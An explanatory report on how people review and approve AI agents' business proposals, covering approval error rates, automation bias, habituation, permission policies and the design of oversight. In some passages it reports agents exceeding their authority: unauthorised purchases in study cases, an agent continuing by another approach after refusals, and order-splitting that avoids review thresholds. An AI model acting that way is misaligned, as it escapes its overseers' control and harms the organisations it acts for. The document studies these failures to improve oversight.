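# How people judge and approve business proposals prepared by AI agents

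## What an approver has to decide

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps, using tools to search, calculate, write and send messages. Companies have started to let agents prepare business decisions, such as those about supplier contracts, budgets and investments. The agent submits a proposal, a document that recommends an action and gives the reasons and evidence for it (sources, figures, quotations, records). A person, the approver, accepts or refuses the proposal. Acceptance leads to a commitment, an act that binds the organisation, such as a signature, an order or a payment.

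Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, describe such an arrangement with an imagined agent in the accounts department of a mid-sized firm. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order and drafts a short memo on any discrepancy. It then prepares an approval packet with a summary, supporting links and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. It can ask for missing papers on its own, but it cannot release a payment until a manager signs off. In the 2025 surveys they cite, between 23% and 35% of organisations had some form of agentic AI.

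### One contract, four questions

Consider an invented case. A company's purchasing agent has instructions to find a packaging supplier. It may propose a contract of two years at most, and it may not offer exclusivity. The agent submits a three-year exclusive contract worth $600,000, with a comparison of three suppliers and 40 factual claims to support it. The approver has to answer four questions:

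1. Are the facts right?
2. Does the evidence support the conclusion?
3. Is the proposal within the agent's authority?
4. Is it a good decision, even if all of that holds?

Checking the facts means comparing each claim with a record outside the proposal, such as a supplier's own quotation or a delivery log. The number of claims makes this hard. If a proposal had 40 claims, each with a 98% chance of being right, and errors were independent, all 40 would be right only about 45% of the time (0.98^40). Many errors would be harmless, but a wrong unit price could reverse the ranking of the suppliers.

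A proposal's claims can all be true and still not support its recommendation. For example, the proposal might compare one supplier's price for a three-year order with the others' prices for a single year, or leave out a supplier with a better offer. Checking each figure against its source would not reveal either problem.

The packaging proposal overreaches, meaning that it goes beyond what the company authorised, in two ways. Its three-year term exceeds the two-year limit, and it includes exclusivity, which the instructions rule out. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a design for software built around agents, calls the range of permitted behaviour a "behavioral envelope". In this design, separate software enforces the envelope, so control does not depend on the agent's self-restraint, and execution pauses at set checkpoints to get a person's permission or clarification.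 A limit on contract length is well suited to automatic enforcement, but a ban on exclusivity is harder to enforce because a clause can oblige the company to buy all its boxes from one supplier without using the word. The approver needs to see the agent's instructions as well as the proposal, because the instructions contain the limits. An approver with the power to grant an exception may still want the three-year deal, but should know that it is an exception.

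Suppose the agent comes back with a two-year, non-exclusive contract and every claim checks out. The company might still be better off refusing, because it may plan to drop the product that needs the boxes, or the approver may have heard that the supplier is about to be sold. An approver can't settle whether to accept from the file alone, and two competent approvers may decide differently.

### Two ways to be wrong

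A proposal is defective if it fails any of the four questions badly enough that the company should not accept it as written. Otherwise it is sound. Sending a proposal back for changes counts as refusing it. An approver can accept or refuse either kind of proposal, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Approver approves | Approver refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound proposal** | Correct approval | Wrongful rejection |
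| **Defective proposal** | Wrongful approval | Correct refusal |

The wrongful approval rate is the share of defective proposals that approvers accept, and the wrongful rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that they refuse. Neither rate is very informative without the other.

Suppose 80 of 100 proposals are sound and 20 are defective. An approver who signs everything has a wrongful rejection rate of 0% but a wrongful approval rate of 100%. For an approver who refuses everything, the rates are reversed. An approver who reads the proposals might accept 5 of the 20 defective ones (25%) and refuse 8 of the 80 sound ones (10%). Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for these two rates. The approver who reads the proposals gets 87 decisions right, but the one who signs everything still gets 80 right. If only 2 of the 100 proposals were defective, signing everything would be right 98%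 of the time.

A display can reduce unsafe approvals simply by making people reject everything, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests. Its 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions on actions an agent proposed, half of which breached the user's stated limits. With a conventional prompt that briefly described the next action, participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests (55%) and refused 10 of 120 legitimate ones (8%). With a fuller display that restated the user's limits and described the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 29 unsafe requests (24%) and refused 17 legitimate ones (14%).

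That is 37 fewer wrongful approvals and 7 more wrongful rejections, though with 20 people per display the 7 may be due to chance. The trade-off also depends heavily on how common defects are. If the same rates held in an office where 20 in 1,000 requests were unsafe, the fuller display would prevent about 6 wrongful approvals and add about 57 wrongful rejections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how much effort reviewing takes.

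### Scoring reviewers who mark errors

A reviewer's final yes or no is weak evidence of how well they read the document, so some researchers ask reviewers to mark the errors they find. The researchers then score these marks with measures from information retrieval.

- Precision is the number of real errors marked, divided by all the marks the reviewer made.
- Recall is the number of real errors marked, divided by all the errors in the document.
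- F1 combines them: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If 5 of the 40 claims in the packaging proposal are wrong and a reviewer marks 6 as wrong, 3 of them correctly, precision is 3/6, or 0.50, and recall is 3/5, or 0.60. F1 is 0.55. A reviewer who marks all 40 claims has perfect recall but a precision of only 0.125. The ordinary average of the two is 0.56, but F1 is 0.22 because it is a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower number. A reviewer who marks a single claim, correctly, has perfect precision, a recall of 0.20 and an F1 of 0.33.

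Wiles and colleagues asked human-resources and finance managers to review documents with built-in errors, and used F1 as their main measure. (Their draft, marked preliminary, calls F1 a weighted average, but the standard formula is the harmonic mean above.) Managers who believed they had used an AI tool to draft the documents averaged 0.48. Readers can't tell from that figure alone how many errors the managers missed, because a manager who marks little but accurately, with precision of 0.90 and recall of 0.33, scores the same as one with 0.48 on both.

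F1 also gives every error the same weight. In the packaging case, a reviewer could find all five wrong figures, miss the three-year term, and still score very well. Marking errors is also different from deciding whether to approve, since a reviewer may find most of the mistakes and approve the proposal anyway.

### What earlier research on automation found

An approver has to decide whether to rely on an automated system's work. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem long before language models, mostly in cockpits, control rooms and ships. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation failed and it drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew stepping in. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their benefit.

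In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley reviewed this research and gave the failures names that are still in use. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without regard to how rare the fault is. If 10,000 checks include 10 real faults, an alarm that catches all 10 but also sounds in 1% of the healthy cases will sound about 110 times, and about 100 of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns from this to ignore the alarm will ignore the real faults too. Abuse is a failure by designers and managers, who automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people who must work with it. It can promote both misuse and disuse.

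Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for or weighing other information. It can cause errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or errors of commission, when a person acts on wrong advice. Researchers had usually treated it separately from complacency, which is when people monitor a machine less carefully. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) combined the two in one model based on attention. It found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, conditions that are fairly typical of a purchasing manager's day.

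Over-reliance means accepting an agent's proposal when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting one that is right. Both terms describe outcomes, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one of several possible causes of over-reliance, since an approver who checks carefully but misses a subtle mistake has also accepted a wrong proposal. The approval looks the same in either case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers the review of software changes, warns that a change that is easy to approve can look much like one that somebody has verified.

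Better agents do not necessarily remove the problem. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to stay attentive as the quality of the AI rises. A reviewer working with a strong system may then get worse results than one working with a weaker system. A long run of sound proposals prepares an approver poorly for a defective one.

### From an alarm to an argued case

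An alarm or a risk score is a single output that the operator can often compare with another instrument, and it eventually proves right or wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), describes how the overseer's job has grown beyond checking such outputs. Long generated text often has no single correct answer to check against, and it may present fabrications as fact. With agents, the overseer must also follow a series of intermediate steps, judge each decision point as an expert in the task would, and foresee unintended effects.

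An argued case also makes automation bias harder to define. In older research, a careful operator was one who looked at other information. The approver of the packaging contract can look at 40 claims and a comparison table, but the agent selected all of it. Even an approver who diligently reads every page may see only what favours the recommendation. The signs of quality that readers look for in a colleague's memo are also less useful here. Mitchell and colleagues point to studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy.

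A proposal can also be partly wrong, unlike an alarm, which is either true or false as a whole. If 37 of its 40 claims are right, over-reliance may mean accepting the three wrong ones because the rest looked solid. Under-reliance may mean rejecting a good contract over one misspelt address.

Stated reasons can help an approver by providing specific points to test, which a bare alarm does not. Early results on how much people gain from this are mixed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a display that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and raised their confidence, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

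### How close the studies come to the real task

Very few studies combine a proposal from an agent, a professional approver and a binding commitment. Combining one experiment on professional reviewers with another on agents does not reliably fill this gap. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) explains that two sound results support a joint conclusion only if they match in object, population, conditions, outcome and period, or if separate evidence bridges the differences. For example, a study of how often an AI system errs and a study of how often lawyers catch errors may both concern "legal work" and still not support a joint conclusion.

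| Study | Who reviewed | What they judged | What followed from the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | 813 managers in human resources and finance | Five job descriptions or budget documents, in 20 minutes | A reward or penalty for the choice to request further review; no real budget or hire |
| Hossain and colleagues | 80 unpaid volunteers from social media communities | Single actions by an agent in email, cloud documents and procurement | No real transfer or purchase |
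| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Participants in three user studies | An agent's steps in question-answering tasks | No business commitment |

The managers in the first study are in the right profession, but they corrected drafts instead of deciding on a recommendation with evidence attached. The volunteers in the second study decided on an agent's requests, some of them about procurement. Their median decision time was 16 to 39 seconds, depending on the display, which is too short to check one supplier quotation, let alone 40 claims. Participants in all three studies made decisions without spending their own organisation's money or having to live with the result for three years.

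The studies also cover the four questions unevenly. Marking errors in a budget mostly tests whether people catch wrong facts, and the agent's requests in Hossain and colleagues' study test whether people notice a breach of authority. Much less of the research tests whether people can judge if the evidence supports the recommendation. Almost none tests whether they can judge if the deal is a good one, probably because an experimenter needs a known right answer to score against. The percentages are therefore a weak basis for predicting how often a purchasing manager would sign the packaging contract. Differences between two displays or two labels within one experiment may carry over better, though that is also an assumption.

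## Choosing which commitments a person must approve

Before anyone reviews the packaging contract, the company has to decide whether such contracts need a person's approval. It can require approval for every action the agent proposes, or only for commitments above a certain size. Or it can write standing rules that allow some kinds of action, forbid others and send the rest to a person.

### Approve everything, set a threshold or write rules

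Approving every action gives a person the chance to stop any mistake, including kinds that nobody foresaw. It suits a new agent whose error rate the company does not yet know. But the burden grows with the number of requests, and some people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, for example through a "YOLO mode" setting, because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. The count leaves out everyone who used such a setting without harm, so it does not measure how risky the setting is.

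A threshold saves the approver's time for the largest commitments, and it is easy to state and to enforce in software. Its main weakness is that an agent can stay under it by placing many small orders, even if it isn't trying to avoid review. Ten $900 orders to one supplier in a month commit the company to $9,000, but none would trigger a $1,000 limit. A monthly limit on the total committed to each supplier would catch them.

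Standing rules sort actions by kind. The packaging company might always allow reorders from current suppliers, never allow exclusivity, and require the agent to ask before it approaches a new supplier. Managers can discuss such rules without a deadline or a persuasive proposal in front of them, and the rules work when no approver is available. But whoever writes them cannot foresee every case, and an agent may find a way around a refusal. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, refused several permission requests, then saw the agent carry on with another approach and could not tell whether it still respected the limit. A rule should therefore describe the outcome to prevent, such as being bound to a single supplier, and not just one action that leads to it.

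### When a review pays for itself

The expected value of having a person review a proposal is:

p·h·L − (1 − p)·f·D − c

- p is the chance that the proposal is defective.
- h is the chance that the approver catches the defect.
- L is the loss that the company avoids by catching it.
- f is the chance that the approver refuses a sound proposal.
- D is the cost of refusing a sound proposal.
- c is the cost of the review itself.

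The first term is the benefit of stopping bad proposals, and the second is the loss from stopping good ones. The catch rate h is 1 minus the wrongful approval rate, and f is the wrongful rejection rate.

The inputs in the next two examples are invented. For the packaging contract, suppose p is 5%, h is 45%, L is $60,000, f is 10%, D is $2,000 and c is $150. The review prevents an expected loss of $1,350 (0.05 × 0.45 × $60,000). Wrongful refusals cost $190 on average (0.95 × 0.10 × $2,000), and the review itself costs $150. That leaves an expected gain of about $1,010, even though the approver misses more than half the defects.

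Now suppose the agent wants to reorder $400 worth of tape, with p, h and f unchanged. Suppose also that a defect would waste the whole $400, refusing a sound order costs $20 and a review costs $15. The review prevents an expected loss of $9, but it costs $15 plus an expected $1.90 from wrongful refusals. The company therefore loses about $8 each time somebody checks such an order.

By the same formula, with the other inputs unchanged, reviewing the packaging contract stops being worthwhile if the defect rate falls below about 1.3% or the catch rate falls below about 11%. A company rarely knows either rate at the start, but it can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors. Until then, it can at least see which guess the decision depends on.

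The average loss can be small even when one possible loss would bankrupt the company. If one order in 10,000 could do this, the owners may want a person to review every order, even where the formula gives a negative figure. The formula also assumes that reviews don't affect each other, but a reviewer may do worse on the hundredth review of the day than on the first.

### Value, reversibility, novelty and length

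Four features of a commitment help to estimate the inputs without calculating them afresh each time.

**Value** mostly affects L, but the order's price can be a poor guide to L. If a production line can't run without the part in the $400 order, the loss from a wrong part might be $20,000. With the other invented inputs unchanged, the review would then be worth about $433.

**Reversibility** limits L, the loss from a bad commitment. The packaging contract costs $600,000 over three years, or about $16,700 a month. If the company could leave on 90 days' notice without a penalty, a bad choice would commit it to about $50,000. A payment to a fraudulent account may be impossible to recover, so a small payment can deserve more scrutiny than a large order that the company can cancel.

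**A new counterparty** raises p. A new supplier has no delivery record with the company, and the agent has fewer internal records to check the supplier's claims against. A familiar supplier with new bank details also counts as a new counterparty here.

**Length of the obligation** raises both p and L, because the company's needs may change and a mistake goes on costing money. A $500 monthly subscription with a five-year term is a $30,000 commitment, but it would pass under a $1,000 threshold if the software checked only the monthly payment.

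Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, studied how people weigh some of these features in automatic purchases. Fifteen annotators, including two of the paper's authors, played shoppers described in written profiles. They judged 270 cases in which an agent had found an item of clothing or a hotel room, and chose the furthest step they would let it take: don't buy, confirm first, or buy automatically. The researchers started from a favourable case, with a good match, full information, a normal price, a right of return and no hurry, then usually changed one feature at a time.

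Even in the favourable case, the annotators did not allow automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments, mostly asking to confirm first. Outright refusals rose from 4 of 63 judgments to 24 of 62 when the item came at a deep, unexplained discount from a new seller without ratings. Because the price and the seller changed together, the rise does not isolate the effect of novelty.

The annotators' agreement was only about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed most on reversibility and least on price and on how well the item suited the shopper. Unlike individual shoppers, a purchasing department needs a shared rule for what requires approval, and these results suggest that its managers would not arrive at one by each using their own judgment. Reversibility may be an easier starting point for that rule than price. However, the annotators were spending imaginary money on shoes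 and hotels, and the study did not cover how long an obligation lasts.

Shimizu and colleagues also gave the cases to 16 language models. When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated ceiling, the models almost never bought (0.4% of cases). They were much less reliable when the limit required judgment. As the researchers made the instructions more permissive, the share of final-sale clothing that the models declined to buy on their own fell from 92% to 17%. Giving each model a written summary of one annotator's preferences reduced unauthorised purchases in all 16, but the models still bought in 11% to 48% of the cases where that annotator had not allowed it. A company that wants a person to approve every irreversible payment should therefore use software to block those payments until they are approved, because the agent may not follow an instruction to wait.

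### Do rules written in advance stop overreach?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of giving an agent permission. The 113 participants, US residents from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and other errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were required for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

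One group approved or refused every action. In the automatic group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It let 8 run and sent 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. Participants in the policy group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

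| Condition | Participants | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Total time, including writing rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Policy written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The policy group blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). It blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. The policy group saw fewer prompts than the group that approved each action, but the total time it saved was too small to distinguish from chance. All three groups completed the required tasks at a high rate.

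The weak protection came mostly from the rules that people chose. Of 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, and when prompted, participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they saw. Another 15 ran under "allow" rules. Some participants also contradicted their earlier answers, approving 24 of 56 overreach actions that they had said, before the simulated day began, the agent should never take.

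It is unclear why the policy group approved so much. Its members saw prompts only for categories they had marked "ask", so their approvals are not directly comparable with those of people who saw every action. The groups also differed in several ways at once. Late in the study, Yan added participants to the policy group only, but the result was similar among the 94 people who joined before that. Participants did not risk real money or data.

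The experiment is weak evidence against rules that settle a question in advance. Every private-data action in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the required tasks, yet only 10 of 35 people chose it. For the packaging company, a "no exclusivity" rule would settle the question in advance instead of leaving it to a busy approver, as "ask me about unusual terms" would. In a company, a finance director might also write the rules while a purchasing manager handles the requests, but the experiment did not test this arrangement.

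### How much review a reliability target requires

A company can also route proposals by how likely the agent is to be wrong. READY, a framework from the AI company Scale AI, calculates how much human review a system needs to reach a chosen level of reliability. The agent finishes a case and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a person. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

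R = c·a + (1 − c)·a_h

Here c is the share of cases accepted without review (not the review cost, as in the earlier formula), a is the share of those cases that are right, and a_h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied the framework to 16 agent systems and 750 clinical audits, in which an agent had to answer a question about a patient's record. They used half the audits to choose each system's threshold and the other half to test it. To pass, a system needed statistical evidence that its reliability was at least 76%, so most systems that passed scored well above that.

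GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate without help (72.8% and 72.5% of cases), but GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, the review share ranged from 10.9%, for a system that failed the test, to 100%, for one that gave so few distinct confidence levels that no usable threshold reached the target. At a target of 85%, every system would have needed a person to review more than 90% of cases.

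No clinicians reviewed the cases, so these figures depend on an assumption by Chatrath and colleagues that 90% of the cases selected for review would end up right. With Sonnet 5, the results imply that about 84% of the other cases were right, for an overall reliability of 85.6%. If only 70% of the cases selected for review ended up right, Sonnet 5's overall reliability would be about 80%. Sonnet 5 would still have passed the test, but GPT-5.4 would have failed, because it could pass only if at least 80.5% of those cases ended up right.

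The case study also counted every error equally. The approver would never see a mistaken $600,000 contract if the agent was confident in it, but would have to review a $400 order if the agent was unsure. The framework allows a company to add a limit on losses, which a purchasing department would need. A simple way to do this is to send a proposal to a person if the stakes are high or the agent's confidence is low.

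### How often an agent should stop and ask

Before an agent presents a packaging proposal, it searches for suppliers, requests quotations, compares them and drafts a contract. If it misread the box dimensions at the start, all the later work is wasted, and an approver who sees only the finished proposal has to find the cause.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, modelled how often an agent should pause for confirmation. They first watched eight people supervise agents and saw a common sequence. People confirmed whether the result looked right, diagnosed where it went wrong, corrected the mistake and waited while the agent redid the work. The model looks for the checkpoints that minimise the expected time of this sequence. If a person last confirmed step i and the next check comes after step j, the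 expected time to finish is the sum of:

- the time to confirm step j;
- the chance that every step since i was right, times the expected time for the remaining steps;
- for each step where the first error might have occurred, the chance of that, times the time to diagnose, correct and redo the work and then finish the task.

Small chances of error compound, as with the 40 claims in the packaging proposal. An eight-step task with 87.5% accuracy per step finishes without an error only 34% of the time. The algorithm starts from the last step, which is always checked, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each earlier point. In one five-step example, a person who had just confirmed step 2 would check again after step 3 and could then wait until step 5.

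In a test of the schedule, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents in shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. The scheduled checks saved about 29% of the time when an error came early in the task and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

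A purchasing manager might therefore gain most from confirming the requirements and the shortlist before the agent asks for quotations, though the contract itself would still need approval. However, the model minimises time and does not count the money lost when an error gets through. It also assumes that a person can tell right from wrong output at each check, which is doubtful when choosing between two reasonable suppliers. Zhou and colleagues suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

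### What repetition does to an approver

Requiring more approvals does not always increase protection. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. In the model, safety is highest when the agent sends the reviewer only some of its actions rather than all of them. This result depends on assumptions about fatigue, so it may not hold if real reviewers behave differently.

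Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for it in 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

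Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period that may have improved them. Better code could also explain the fall in comments, since it gives reviewers less to comment on. Approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which is somewhat stronger evidence for habituation because improving agents should have affected new and experienced reviewers alike. The study did not record how many defects reviewers missed.

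A long record of approvals is weak evidence that an agent should be given more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes this point about software practitioners, whose repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Before a company raises an agent's spending limit because of 200 approvals in a row, it should thoroughly check a sample of the approved proposals.

Rare errors cause a separate problem, known as the low-prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to see. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage scans. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to need more evidence before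 they report one. Some of the misses may be hasty responses, since *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) found far fewer when participants could correct their previous answer.

The effect also occurs among professionals. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the normal work of a screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in the set, but only about 12% when they read the same set in a session where half the cases were cancers.

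These experiments suggest that an approver's catch rate, h, may fall as agents improve and the share of defective proposals, p, falls. They do not predict what that catch rate will be, because finding a tumour in an image is different from finding an unfair comparison in a contract. If only 2% of packaging proposals were defective and the other invented inputs stayed the same, a review would be worth $194 at a catch rate of 45%, but only $14 at 30%. One response is to set a threshold that sends approvers fewer proposals, with a higher share of likely defects.

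In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an okay job and "pretty quickly" a poor one. He compares them with nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. The article, which takes his comments from an interview with The Register, gives no measurements to support this opinion. His preferred controls include fixed bans on destructive actions and a maximum set of privileges for each agent, though he does not claim that they are foolproof.

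The decline can also be hard to notice from inside a company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an analytical framework without new data, warns that agents may outpace their reviewers long before a failure gets through. If few proposals have been defective so far, a manager may mistake the absence of losses for evidence that the approvals are working.

### Why approval has to come before the agent commits

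An approval step can prevent a commitment only if it comes before the agent makes one. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract by interacting with each other even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. If a purchasing agent can accept a supplier's offer by email, a manager who opens the proposal an hour later may be reviewing a contract that already binds the company.

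An agent's statements can make a company liable even when the agent signs nothing. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on the airline's website chatbot, which wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract, and its decision does not bind other courts. The case still gives a company reason to control what its agent promises during negotiations, as well as what it signs. If a purchasing agent can request quotations but needs approval to send acceptances or promises, the approver can still decide whether to go ahead.

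## Naming who drafted the proposal and who answers for it

Before the packaging contract reaches an approver, the company has to choose how to describe who drafted it. The cover could read "drafted with AI software", or it could give the name and job title the company has assigned to its agent. Some companies also list agents on the organisation chart beside human staff. Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 human-resources and finance managers and found that 23% worked at such a company, while 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

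### Three labels on the same drafts

In January 2026, Wiles and colleagues tested whether the label affects how carefully managers review work. Everyone had 20 minutes for the same five job descriptions or budget documents, which contained planted errors, and only the introduction differed.

- **AI tool (261 managers):** the manager had drafted the documents with an AI tool that they had recently started using.
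- **AI employee (274):** the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI system that had been the manager's direct report for six months and appeared on the department's organisation chart.
- **Human employee (278):** the drafts came from Alex, a person with the same position and the same six months in the team.

Overall, the AI-employee label made no reliable difference to review quality among the 713 of 813 managers who submitted marked documents. Compared with the AI-tool label, it lowered F1, the combined score for marking errors, by 0.003. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.04 to a rise of about 0.03, so a large average effect is unlikely.

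The label seemed to matter to managers whose companies already list AI agents on their charts. Each manager also divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders, the AI system and anyone else.

| Outcome | Change with AI-employee label, all managers | Level with AI-tool label, firms that list agents | Change with AI-employee label, firms that list agents |
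|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for further review, with a possible penalty | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

### What fell by 16%

Most accounts quote a 16% fall in "error catching" or "error detection". This is the relative fall in F1 (0.069 ÷ 0.44), not in errors found, because F1 also drops when a reviewer marks correct text as wrong. The share of errors that these managers found fell from 37% with the AI-tool label to about 30%, a relative drop of 19%. Their precision also fell, from 70% to about 62%.

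Some popular accounts also omit that the result depends on whether a company lists agents on its organisation chart. A summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports only that 18% fewer errors were found in a study of more than 1,200 managers. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the group with the AI employee found fewer errors, without mentioning the condition. At companies that don't list agents, F1 was slightly higher with the AI-employee label (by 0.015), a difference well within chance.

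These results come from the preliminary draft of March 2026. The abstract for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles*, held in April 2026, repeats the 16% figure and the 44% relative rise in requests for review. A version with a new subtitle came out in July, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports the same 16% and 23% figures from that version. The more detailed figures, such as those for precision and recall, may have changed since March.

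### How far to trust the subgroup result

A researcher who finds no average effect can split the sample by industry, seniority, firm size and so on until some group shows one. If 20 such splits each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, we would expect one false alarm, so it matters whether the researchers chose this split in advance. The trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, governance preferences and attitudes to AI as outcomes. It does not mention organisation charts or the division of responsibility. Both may be in the detailed analysis plan, which is not public.

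One strength of the subgroup is that managers answered the survey question about charts roughly a week before they saw any label, so the label can't have influenced their answers.

The draft's graphs show 90% intervals, which exclude zero more easily than the usual 95% ones. The most direct test compares the label's effect at companies that list agents with its effect at companies that don't. For F1, the difference is −0.084, with a 90% interval of about −0.15 to −0.02, and the 95% interval only just excludes zero. For requests for further review, the difference is 25 points, and both intervals clearly exclude zero. For responsibility assigned to oneself, it is about −10 points, and the 95% interval just includes zero. The subgroup is also small. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, that would be about 190 people, or just over 60 per label.

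Wiles and colleagues checked whether another factor explained the split by organisation chart. They repeated the analysis with daily AI use, work in the technology industry and firms of more than 1,000 people, and none produced the same pattern. Companies that list agents on their charts tend to be large, but the label shifted responsibility away from managers mainly at smaller firms.

However, each check replaced the chart question with a single other feature instead of testing the two together. Companies that list agents also have more lower-level managers in the sample (43% against 30%) and more leaders who describe AI as a teammate (51% against 24%), and the checks covered neither difference. The researchers randomised only the label, since they couldn't randomly assign companies to put agents on their charts. The experiment therefore does not show that adding an agent to the chart makes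 managers less careful.

The introductions differed in familiarity as well as label. A manager might check a tool they had just started using more closely than the work of a colleague of six months, whatever the colleague was called. But in the human-employee group, Alex had also been a direct report for six months, and at companies that list agents, F1 did not fall with the human label. Familiarity alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

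HCAMag and Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, go further and say that managers reviewed drafts most carefully when they thought a person had written them. The draft paper offers little support for this, because managers across the full sample scored almost exactly the same with the human label as with the AI-tool label.

Afterwards, only about 76% of the AI-tool group could correctly report who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of the AI-employee group. This may have hidden real effects, because a label can't do much to influence managers who have forgotten or misread it.

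The subgroup result is a reason to take an easy precaution, such as not giving the agent a human name, but it is too uncertain to support a forecast of how many more errors a company would miss.

### Why a label could shift responsibility

Wiles and colleagues explain the result through accountability. People tend to put more effort into a judgment when they expect to justify it. A manager who drafts a budget with an AI tool is likely to treat the tool like a spreadsheet and see any mistakes as their own. If an AI "employee" drafted the budget, the manager is supervising someone else's work and finds it more natural to blame the "employee". One manager they interviewed said of an AI system's mistakes, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

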